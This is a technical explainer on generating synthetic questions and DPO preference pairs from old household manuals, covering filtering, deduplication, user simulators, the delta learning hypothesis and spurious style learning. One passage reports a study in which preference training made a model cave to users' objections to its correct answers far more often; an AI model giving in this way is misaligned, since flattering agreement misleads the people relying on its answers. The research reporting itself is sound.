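Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, tested whether a question leads back to the answer it came from:

1. A model picks a short answer from a passage, such as "1903" from a text about baseball.
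2. Another model writes a question for it: "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
3. A third model receives the question and the passage and finds the answer again.
4. The pair stays in the data only if the two answers match.

From 8 million stretches of Wikipedia text, one set of models produced 2.4 million pairs that passed the check, and another produced 3.2 million. The researchers read 46 pairs that passed and 44 that failed, and found that 39% of the first group were correct, against 16% of the second. The check helped a good deal, but most of what it kept was still wrong. Models pretrained on the checked data also did better than those pretrained on unchecked data. Current generators make far fewer mistakes than those of 2019, so the share of correct pairs among those that pass should now be much higher.

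Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *PAQ*, made the third step harder by having the checking model search Wikipedia for the answer instead of giving it the source passage. Of 58.0 million generated questions, 31.7 million passed the easier check but only 14.1 million passed the harder one, because many could be answered only with the source at hand. They then tested each set in a system that answers a new question by looking up the most similar stored one. Its accuracy on real Google queries was 30.6% with the unchecked questions, 34.9% with those that passed the easier check and 44.3% with those that passed the harder one.

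Even so, in a manual check of 50 questions from the final collection, only 82% captured the passage accurately. One asked "how many jersey does mitch richmond have in the nba", with the answer 2, which was his shirt number. A model that checks the questions misses such errors when it misreads the text in the same way as the model that wrote them. The risk is greater when one model both writes and checks the questions, as GPT-4 did in *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023). *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends checking with a different and preferably stronger model.

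The rule has to change for the manuals, because a hundred-word answer will never match exactly. The builder can search the corpus for the 20 passages closest to a question, add the source if it is missing, shuffle them, and ask a second model which ones answer the question well. The builder keeps the question if the source is among those chosen. The model must be allowed to choose several, since half a dozen manuals may discuss ink stains, and limiting it to one would throw out the most ordinary household questions.

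This check favours questions that give away the remedy. "Can I use milk or lemon juice on an ink stain?" names the remedies, which makes its passage easy to find, so the builder has to look for such questions separately.

### Near-duplicates

To find near-duplicates, the builder uses an embedding model to turn each question into a vector, then runs a script that groups questions whose vectors are closer than a threshold. The builder sets the threshold by reading pairs on either side of it. The share of questions removed varies widely. *KARL* (2026), which generated questions to train search agents, lost between 6% and 40% of them in four rounds of deduplication. Those rounds also removed questions close to its validation set. *SPARK* lost 3.0% when it removed duplicates and overlaps with tests.

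Questions from real users also contain duplicates. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) started with 732,392 conversations between people and chatbots and had 453,889 opening messages left after removing duplicates.

*KARL* also drops a question if its answer is identical to another's. Applied to the manuals, that rule would leave only one question per passage. Lewis and colleagues kept paraphrases on purpose because each added wording improved their look-up system. A student that trains on the questions gains less from the twentieth version of one request, so the builder might keep two or three from each group, preferably with different passages. Similarity scores can be wrong in both directions. "Ink on linen" and "ink on leather" look alike but need different advice, while a two-word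 search and a long story about a spilled bottle can be the same request.

| Check (invented numbers) | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written | | 27,000 |
| Passage answers the question | 4,300 | 22,700 |
| Question makes sense alone | 700 | 22,000 |
| Round trip | 4,200 | 17,800 |
| Near-duplicates | 2,800 | 15,000 |

### Estimating the errors that remain

The builder now draws 200 of the 15,000 questions at random and reads each beside its passage, marking it good or bad by a written rule. Say 12 are bad. The best estimate of the error rate is 12/200, or 6%, which would mean 900 bad questions in the whole set. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval around that estimate:

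$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, 0.06, $n$ is the sample size, 200, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95%. The interval is 3.5% to 10.2%, or about 520 to 1,530 bad questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives a real example, in which a person read 100 pairs of questions that an ambiguity filter would keep and found 2.0% ambiguous, with an interval of 0.6% to 7.0%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as much reading. A sample of 200 with no errors is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%.

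It also helps to read 100 of the 12,000 rejected questions. If 40 of them are good, the checks have thrown away about 4,800 good questions. That is acceptable if the losses are spread evenly, but they probably aren't. The generator wrote 9,000 questions in each of three forms, and the survivors might be 6,200 plain sentences, 5,500 short accounts and only 3,300 search-box queries. Short queries are often vague, and a judge can't easily confirm that a passage fits a vague question. The checks therefore leave a smaller share of vague questions than the generator wrote, which matters if real users often ask them.

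### How model-written questions differ from people's

*Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares human questions with questions that four models wrote from Wikipedia paragraphs, 1,024 per model. The human questions come from TriviaQA, written by trivia enthusiasts, and HotpotQA, written by paid workers who had the text in front of them.

| | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Four models |
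|---|---|---|---|
| Ask who someone is or who did something | 34% | 40% | 9–15% |
| Ask for a description or explanation | 3% | 2% | 27–45% |
| Standard deviation of length, in words | 6.5 | 10.0 | 3.6–5.6 |

The questions had similar average lengths, but the models' questions varied less in length. The paid workers' questions clustered on the beginning of the text, while the models' were spread almost evenly along it. Neither human group was asking because it needed to know, so these differences may not hold for people who do. The preference for descriptive questions suits the manuals, since the answers are whole paragraphs. However, a typical model-written question drew on only about 30% of the words in its paragraph, and if the rest of a passage is irrelevant to the question, the student model learns to include irrelevant material in its answers.

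Models also stay closer to the source's wording than people do. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), exam questions written by ChatGPT scored 0.21 for similarity to the course textbook, against 0.14 for the instructor's own. *AGENT-CQ* (2024), which studies the clarifying questions that search systems ask, found that some openings, such as "What specific", appeared almost only in questions written by models.

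The gap is wider with real users. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) reports that a strong model playing a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the user in 165 customer-service tasks, a role usually given to a model. Short messages made up 29.0% of the people's turns and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Both studies cover whole conversations, in which people can leave out what they have already said, so opening questions may differ less.

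### Models trained to write like users

Prompting a model to be brief changes the length of its questions but leaves other differences from real ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones and measured its performance by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No prompt brought the AUC below 0.85. It fell to 0.45 when they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on real messages and then on the messages of its own that a classifier rated most human. The test used only 82 held-out turns, but the difference is large.

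Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, built a general model of this kind. They had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each of 384,336 conversations with ChatGPT. They then fine-tuned a Llama 3 base model with 8 billion parameters to write the user's messages from the summary and the conversation so far. Training, validation and test data came from different users. On the detector Pangram, text from the resulting model, UserLM-8b, had an average score of 80% for being human, compared with 90% for text from real users and 3% for text from GPT-4o playing a user.

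GPT-4o scored 74.6% on coding and mathematics problems posed in conversation when another GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b passed on somewhat less of the task information than the GPT-4o user did and often added extra demands, so part of the drop may be unrelated to realism.

UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index of resemblance to human users, below most of the prompted models and well below the best, DeepSeek-V3.1, at 76.0. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent instead of playing the user. Zhou and colleagues attribute these problems to its weak grasp of complicated role-play instructions. That weakness would matter less when writing a single question about a stain.

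For the manuals, the generator could reduce each passage to a general aim, such as "get ink out of a tablecloth", and a user model could write the opening message from it. The aim has to stay general because Naous and colleagues found that user models repeat a fully specified one. The generator could also give each invented persona a motive, as *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) does for a million questions drawn from web documents. Combining user models may also help. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators and found that combining two with complementary behaviors came closer to real users than either did alone.

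### What a student misses if every question is tidy

A student model that has learned to associate the manual's voice with tidy questions may stop using that voice when someone types "ink wont come out". Vague questions are a separate problem. Every question in the data has a passage that answers it, so there are no examples in which the right reply is to ask what the stain is. The data also lacks questions based on mistaken beliefs, because the generator takes its facts from the passage.

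The best evidence on fine-tuning with single questions comes from Ma and colleagues, who compared opening messages from real users with Magpie, a set of instructions that chat models wrote with no source text. Each set had 200,000 examples, and Gemma-2-27B wrote the answers for both. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.50 out of 10 on the MT-Bench benchmark after training on the users' messages and 5.82 after training on Magpie. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' earlier finding that human questions made better training data than backtranslated ones. But MT-Bench consists of 80 carefully written tasks, so the result doesn't show how either trained model would handle a carelessly written message.

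In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant in conversations with different simulated users, then had 283 participants compare the results on writing tasks. The copy trained with a prompted role-player won 51% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. Judges' scores for the first copy had risen greatly in conversations with its own role-player, so a test with the same kind of tidy simulated user would have hidden the failure.

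On a benchmark of real requests, the copy trained with the role-player beat the untrained assistant 55% of the time. That rose to 60% when real users supplied just the opening message of each training conversation, and the copy trained with the fine-tuned simulator reached 68%. These copies were trained on conversations of up to five turns with rewards from judges, which is very different from fine-tuning on single questions. It is reasonable to infer the same danger for the manuals, but these results don't show it directly.

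Short questions are easy to add. After the checks, the builder can take a fifth of the 15,000 questions and shorten or misspell them while keeping their passages, then make sure that no edit has changed what the asker needs. Mistaken questions can come from passages that contain a warning. According to the ink passage, soap sets the stain, so the passage is a good answer to "I'm about to scrub an ink stain with soap, is that right?" Vague questions are harder to add because they need replies that ask for details, and manuals don't contain any. A person would have to write those replies, or a model would, which would put the model's prose in the chosen answers.

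## Producing rejected answers with smaller models

The builder now has 15,000 questions, each with a passage that answers it. DPO also needs a worse answer to each question, and how the builder produces that answer affects what the student learns to avoid.

### Four ways to make a worse answer

The method that takes the least compute is to give the question to a smaller model without the passage, which requires one short generation per question and no judge. The hairspray answer to the ink question was produced this way. It differs from the passage in almost every respect, so the student learns mostly to avoid assistant prose and only a little about how to treat ink.

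The student can also supply its own rejected answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a model that has finished SFT and have it answer questions from its own training set. The original answers are the chosen ones, the model's answers are the rejected ones, and the loss has the same form as DPO's. The improved model then answers the questions again for the next round. They call the method SPIN. A student that had finished SFT on the manuals might write this (an invented example):

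> It's best to treat an ink stain at once. You can lay the tablecloth over a basin, pour milk on the stain, then rub it well with soap and hot water. If any mark remains, you can apply a little vinegar before drying the cloth.

This sounds like a manual, but its instructions have the reader put soap on the stain too early. The two styles are similar, so more of the contrast is in the advice.

SPIN raised a 7B model's average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, using 50,000 questions. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32. Two more passes of ordinary SFT over the full dataset of 200,000 dialogues added less than a point. The chosen answers came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues describe the answers as human. Human prose differs more from a student model's output, so these gains may not carry over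 to the manuals.

A third method gives a strong model the passage and tells it to introduce a particular mistake. If the mistake is using soap too early, the model can copy the first three sentences about ink and change the last one:

> The stain needs a wash with soap before you rinse it, because soap will lift the ink that the lemon has loosened.

The two answers are identical up to the word "wash". The shared opening has the same probability in both and cancels in the DPO loss, so the loss compares the answers only from the mistake onward. This method suits a builder who knows which errors matter most, but it teaches the student almost nothing about style.

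The last method keeps the passage and spoils the question. Pham and colleagues chose it because people find it hard to say which of two long stories is better. GPT-4-turbo edited each constraint in an instruction as little as possible, so that the story no longer satisfied it. For the ink passage, the corrupted question could be:

> How do I get an ink stain out of a leather armchair?

The student learns to give the passage a higher probability after the tablecloth question than after this one. Ordinary DPO doesn't fit, because the question-only term in its derivation cancels only when both answers share a question. Pham and colleagues instead adapted ORPO, a method that adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no frozen reference model:

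$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x_w)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x_w$ is the correct instruction, $x_l$ the corrupted one and $y$ the text they share. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.4. Readers generally preferred this model to one tuned with SFT alone, because it worked the constraints in more coherently. For the manuals, the method could teach the student to notice whether a stain is on linen or leather, but not what a bad answer looks like, because the data contains no bad answers.

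### Book chapters and role-played characters

The closest public precedent for the manuals is the Gutenberg DPO dataset, which the developer Jon Durbin released in early 2024. Durbin split public-domain books from Project Gutenberg into chapters and had a language model write a prompt for each one. Other models then wrote chapters from the prompts. The original chapter is the chosen answer and the model's is the rejected one. Other developers have since made similar datasets from more books. The labels are correct only if the original text is better than the model's, which is fairly safe to assume for a novel like *Middlemarch* but less safe for an anonymous manual, whose advice can be out of date.

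In *Open Character Training* (2025), by Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, a strong model answers questions in character, following a description the researchers wrote. The student answers the same questions without the description, and its answers become the rejected ones. DPO then trains the student to prefer the in-character answers, so that it takes on the character without being told to. A second stage adds SFT on text in which the student reflects on its character and talks with itself.

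A builder with no corpus could use this method by describing a Victorian housekeeper. If the manuals are available, using it would make the chosen answers worse, because they would contain a model's imitation of a housekeeper's writing.

### The delta learning hypothesis

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of pairs labelled by their source. They hypothesise that the quality gap between the two answers, the "delta", is enough to drive learning. A student could then improve by training on pairs in which even the chosen answer is no better than what it already writes. SFT on those chosen answers would be useless or harmful, but preference training would take the student beyond them.

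To test this, they defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Before any further training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer.

| Further training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |

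No training answer in the third row had more than three headings, yet the student turned almost every word into a heading. This supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that the student learned to add headings without learning when to stop. Similarly, if every passage in the manuals is a little more formal than its rejected answer, the student could become far more formal than any of the manuals.

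The next experiment tested general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its 3B sibling each answered 50,000 prompts, and the 8B model was then trained to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 63.2, and with SFT on the 8B model's own answers, it fell to 62.7. The gain is small, but it depended on which answer was labelled as better.

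DPO and SFT differed more on a public preference dataset from which Geng and colleagues had removed every answer by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B or better. DPO on the remaining pairs raised the 8B model to 64.5, while SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered it to 56.1.

### An 8B student and two smaller models

Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference data behind Tülu 3 8B. In the original pipeline, large models answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers for about $10,000. In the replacement, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, with no judge. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

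| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, source of the rejected answers | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, source of the chosen answers | 57.5 |
| 8B student before DPO | 57.2 |
| 8B student after DPO on the Qwen pairs | 63.4 |
| 8B student after DPO on the original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

Generating the data with smaller models took about 6% of the original computation. The student ended almost 6 points above the model that wrote its chosen answers. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models raised the student's score to 59.3, although the 1.5B model scored 11.4 points below the student. The score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended requests, rose from 12.2 to 36.1, but one coding score fell from 86.2 to 84.4.

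SFT on answers from the same model family helped only when the model that wrote them was stronger than the student. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model improved the student more than SFT on answers from the 72B model. That comparison favors DPO somewhat, because the student had already had SFT on strong answers and may have had little left to learn from more of them.

### The proof for logistic regression

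Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Here a model is a direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, and it sorts points into two classes by the side on which they fall. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one, $\theta^*$. Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and the less accurate $\theta_r$, label each point, and the student trains to favour the first teacher's label over the second's. On average, each training step moves the student along

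$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

Because the better teacher points closer to the truth, this difference leans towards the truth even if both teachers are poor. The rest of it comes from the teachers' errors. Training helps at first if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle > 0$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines of the angles that the two teachers and the student make with the truth. The vector $e_0$ is the part of the student's direction at right angles to the truth, and $e_\Delta$ is the same part of the teachers' difference. The first term is the useful signal, and the second is the harm done when the teachers' errors line up with the student's.

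Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. The cosines are then 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the useful term is about 0.10. In 2,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so the harmful term is typically about 0.01. Geng and colleagues guarantee that at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. Training for too long still makes the student worse, because it eventually fits the teachers' errors.

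The argument holds only if those errors vary randomly. But models often share training data and therefore make similar mistakes, and a single weak model departs from the manuals in the same ways on every question.

### Preference data for Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes using the method at scale. For the version that reasons at length before answering, further SFT on answers from Qwen 3 32B lowered a 7B student's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Running DPO instead, with the same kind of answers as the chosen ones and answers from Qwen 3 0.6B as the rejected ones, raised the average to 72.9. The chosen answers came from a stronger model than the student, since Qwen 3 32B itself scored 83.2. The team suspects that SFT did harm because the student had already learned from better examples.

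For the version that answers directly, the team first had GPT-4.1 rank answers from a newly updated pool of models. The student averaged 55.4, no better than the 55.5 it got from the preference data for the previous generation, Olmo 2, probably because almost every model in the new pool was good, so the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. Adding weak models to every comparison raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the lowest-scored answer raised it to 57.4. Training on pairs from the 32B and 0.6B models, without a judge, gave 57.6, and mixing them with the judged pairs gave 60.4.

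Some of the team's smaller decisions also apply to the manuals. They filtered the chosen answers for unsuitable topics and mentions of other AI developers, but didn't filter the rejected ones because the student might learn from their faults. In the chat data, they limited the difference in length between the two answers to 100 tokens, since large models write longer replies and the student would otherwise become wordy. They also found that adding more pairs can make the student worse. Two benchmarks stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so the team treated the size of the dataset as a setting to tune.

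### Later tests of the hypothesis

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found that the method also works for mathematical reasoning. An 8B student learned about as much from pairs of unchecked solutions written by a 7B and a 3B model as from verified right and wrong solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. They also built pairs from every combination of right and wrong solutions to 3,500 problems. The student started at about 71.1% and ended between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when wrong solutions were chosen over right ones. These differences are too small to rank the combinations with confidence, but a wrong final answer in the chosen solution didn't ruin the training.

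*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest contrary evidence. The researchers took preference data made for a 1B Olmo 2 model, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and replaced the answers with ones from a single larger model and a single smaller one. Training on the original data raised the Olmo model's average score by 4.80 points, while training on the replacement pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all improved when trained on the original data, but pairs from Qwen 3 4B and 0.6B made half of them worse.

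Geng and colleagues reported the opposite for a 7B Olmo 2 student, which reached 55.0 on pairs from two small Qwen models and 54.8 on the original data. The two studies used different students and generating models, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement. Curci and colleagues argue that the student learns to recognise the two models by their style instead of learning what makes an answer good. In support of this, drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of four students (Gemma 2 2B gained 2.00 points, up from 0.82 with single pairs), although the judged data was still better.

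The chosen answers all come from the manuals, so the builder can't vary their source. Using three or four weak models from different developers would at least vary the source of the rejected ones.

A student can also pick up differences between the two models that have nothing to do with quality. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, then objected to their correct answers. The 7B Olmo 3 model gave in to the objections 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it. When DPO used only the pairs from Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B, the rate was 35%, and reversing the labels on those pairs brought it to 0.6%. The larger Qwen model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, yet the researchers found no example of the behaviour in the preference data.

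Blank and colleagues explain this with the reward that best fits labels assigned by source:

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected sources would write the answer $y$. Any consistent difference between the sources changes this ratio, whether or not the builder wants the student to learn it. In the manuals, $p_C$ describes the old authors, so the ratio reflects their opinions about servants as well as their knowledge of stains.

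### Choosing the size of the gap

To see how large the gap should be, Geng and colleagues paired Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B in all 21 possible ways and had GPT-4o score their answers from 1 to 5. The student's gains grew with the average score gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training on pairs that matched the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. Both answers in these pairs were much better than the student's own, and training lowered the probability of both.

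Lee and colleagues found that widening the gap kept improving results on science and coding questions but hardly helped on the mathematics that the pairs covered. They also scored individual pairs and found that training on the 5,000 with the largest gaps worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

The gap can therefore easily be too small, and these results give little sign that it can be too large. But models wrote both answers in these studies, whereas text from an old manual differs so obviously from a chatbot's answer that a student model could distinguish them within a few words. Once the margin is large, the pair contributes little to the DPO gradient. Using an even weaker model for the rejected answers would mostly add nonsense that the student would never generate.

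The builder can look for a suitable gap with a trial on 200 questions. Several weak models and the SFT student answer each one in a single paragraph of about the passage's length, which removes some differences that don't matter. A judge and a person then score only the advice, ignoring the style. Invented results might look like this:

| Source of the answer | Average score for advice | Gap from the passages |
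|---|---|---|
| Passages | 4.1 | |
| 4B model | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| SFT student | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 2B model | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.6B model | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The 4B model's answers are too good to use as rejected answers here. The 2B model and the SFT student are both reasonable choices, and using both gives some pairs that differ greatly in style and others that differ mainly in content. The 0.55-point threshold comes from general assistant data with a different judge, so the builder should use short DPO runs on the manuals to choose between the candidates. The builder can also add a few hundred answers with deliberate errors of the kinds that would do the most harm. Geng and colleagues suggest corrupting existing text in this way but leave it to future work.

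### When the rejected answer is better than the passage

Rejected answers are useful whether they are plainly wrong, like the one about washing an ink stain in hot water and detergent straight away, or merely bland, such as "Use a stain remover and follow the instructions on the label." The wrong answer gives the student a mistake to avoid, and the bland one pushes it towards specific advice.

Sometimes, though, the weak model's answer is better than the passage. Old household books recommend "salts of lemon", a poisonous oxalate not made from lemons, for removing ink stains. If a passage recommends it without a warning and the weak model suggests ordinary lemon juice, DPO would train the student to prefer the poison.

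Such pairs may be common. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the answers from the 3B and 1.5B models, it disagreed with the size-based label on 19.5% of the pairs. Using GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size-based labels, so scattered mistakes of this kind seem to do little harm.

In the manuals, the wrong labels would cluster in medicine, food preservation and cleaning chemicals, where knowledge has changed most since the books were written. On those subjects they would all bias the student in the same direction, and good pairs on unrelated subjects such as visiting cards would not correct this.

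To find these pairs, the builder can show a judge the question with both answers and ask which advice would work better and be safer, whatever its style. The judge should see each pair in both orders, because judges can favour an answer for its position. The builder flags a pair if the rejected answer wins both times. Say this flags 2,400 of the 15,000 pairs. A person then reads 200 of the flagged pairs and finds that the rejected answer is better in 120, then reads 200 of the others and finds that it is better in 4. The estimated total is 60% of 2,400 plus 2% of 12,600, or about 1,700 pairs. Most of these were flagged, so a person could read all the flagged pairs on the risky subjects.

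A short trial run of DPO is another way to find mislabeled pairs. A label that contradicts the rest of the data is harder to learn, so the pairs that the student still ranks against their labels at the end are worth reading.

The builder should not swap the labels on a bad pair, because that would make the weak model's prose a chosen answer. If the passage is sound and the weak model simply did better, the builder can keep the passage for SFT and get a new rejected answer from a weaker model. If the passage is dangerous, the builder should remove it from the SFT data as well, because SFT would teach the student to reproduce it. The decision is harder when the weak model's advice is better only because it is modern, such as using rubbing alcohol on ballpoint ink. A builder who wants a faithful imitation of the manuals can keep those pairs, but one whose users will follow the advice should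 remove them.

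## What preference training learns from these pairs

The passages and the weak model's answers differ in length, layout, spelling and vocabulary as well as in advice. The student can lower the DPO loss by learning any consistent difference between them, so it could learn to tell them apart without learning anything about stains.

### Easy ways to lower the loss

In the ink pair, the passage opens with "An ink stain on a tablecloth is best treated" and the weak model's answer opens with "Ink stains can be difficult to remove". Learning to avoid the second kind of opening lowers the student's loss on thousands of pairs, while learning that soap fixes ink lowers it on only a few. Changes that lower the loss on all pairs add up from the first step. Once style alone has produced a margin of 4 on the ink pair, the factor that scales its gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.018, and the student can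 learn very little about ink from it.

Some of these differences are plain defects. Scanning software may read "the" as "tbe" or leave a line-end hyphen inside a word. If some passages contain such errors and the weak model never makes them, DPO rewards the student for making them. SFT also teaches the student to copy scanning errors, but only about as often as they occur in the passages, while DPO can push the rate higher.

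Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the student that would minimise the DPO loss exactly:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $p_C$ and $p_R$ are again the probabilities that the chosen and rejected sources would produce the answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 10. If a phrase makes an answer twice as likely to come from the manuals as from the weak model, the ideal student multiplies that answer's weight by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Training normally stops long before this point, but the formula may explain why a preference for three headings over two led to 81 headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

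Preference training can also teach a model to favor a feature that is equally common in chosen and rejected answers. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simplified kind of model can learn to rely on a spurious feature. Either the feature differs on average between chosen and rejected answers, or it varies together with real quality. For example, chosen passages and rejected answers may have the same average length, while the passages with the best advice tend to be longer than their rejected answers. The model then learns to favor length as well as good advice. Both problems depend on how the builder made the pairs, so making more pairs the same way doesn't fix either one.

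### Experiments on length and layout

Curci and colleagues give a formula for the first route. If a share $p_c$ of chosen answers and a share $p_r$ of rejected answers have some feature, a rule that looks only at that feature picks the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

For example, if 60% of the passages and 5% of the weak model's answers contain a semicolon, the semicolon alone is enough to tell them apart with 77.5% accuracy. The student can combine dozens of such clues.

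Length can predict the preferred answer within each subject even if it looks balanced across the whole dataset. For example, recipes may mostly be shorter than their rejected answers, and etiquette passages mostly longer. The student can still use this pattern because the question reveals the subject.

Curci and colleagues measured these clues in the data behind their comparison of single model pairs with a judged pool of models.

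| Source of the pairs | Chosen answer longer | Median difference, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen 3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 |
| Olmo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 |

Length gives almost no clue in the Olmo pair, yet training on such pairs still gave poor results. Curci and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bold type and hash marks, in answers to school mathematics problems. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.83 on an Olmo pair and 1.00, a perfect score, on a second pair picked to show how extreme the problem can be.

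Students trained on single pairs also ranked more of their training pairs correctly than students trained on the judged data, a difference of about 27%, but they did worse on benchmarks. High accuracy on the training pairs can therefore be a warning sign. The formatting clues could plausibly have contributed to the poor benchmark results, but Curci and colleagues didn't test this by removing the clues and retraining.

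In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) studied pairs more like the manuals'. They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on text made from 265 articles and stories. The chosen answers came from the sources, and the rejected ones were the model's own answers to the same questions. About two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the chosen ones only in style. DPO with its original settings lowered accuracy on questions about the texts from 56.2% to at best 52.8%, because it suppressed correct knowledge along with the style.

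Their remedy is to have a judge find the pairs whose rejected answer is correct and reverse their labels. If $p$ is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong, each reversed pair gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$, so that the two groups push the style equally hard in opposite directions. At $p = 1/3$ the weight is one half. Accuracy rose to 59.2%, with an average of 58.6% over three runs. A method that corrected only for length reached 57.3% in a single run, which is within the variation between runs, so length appears to be a minor part of the problem.

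### How the chosen answer loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss falls.

A one-word case shows how it happens. Someone asks whether to put soap on a fresh ink stain. The chosen answer is "No" and the rejected one is "Never". Say the student represents each word by two numbers, the first for denial and the second for emphasis:

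- "Yes" is (−1, 0).
- "No" is (1, 1).
- "Never" is (1, 2).

The student scores each word by multiplying these numbers with those of its internal state and adding up the results, then turns the scores into probabilities. A DPO step moves the internal state along the chosen word minus the rejected word, which is (0, −1). The two words deny equally, so the student learns nothing about denial and only moves away from emphasis. For each unit of movement, the score of "Never" falls by 2, that of "No" by 1, and that of "Yes" by nothing. After two units, with the words' own numbers held fixed, the probabilities are:

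| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| "Yes" | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The log-probability of "No" has fallen by 0.47 and that of "Never" by 2.47, and nearly all the lost probability has gone to the opposite advice. The gap between these log-probabilities has grown by 2, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.60.

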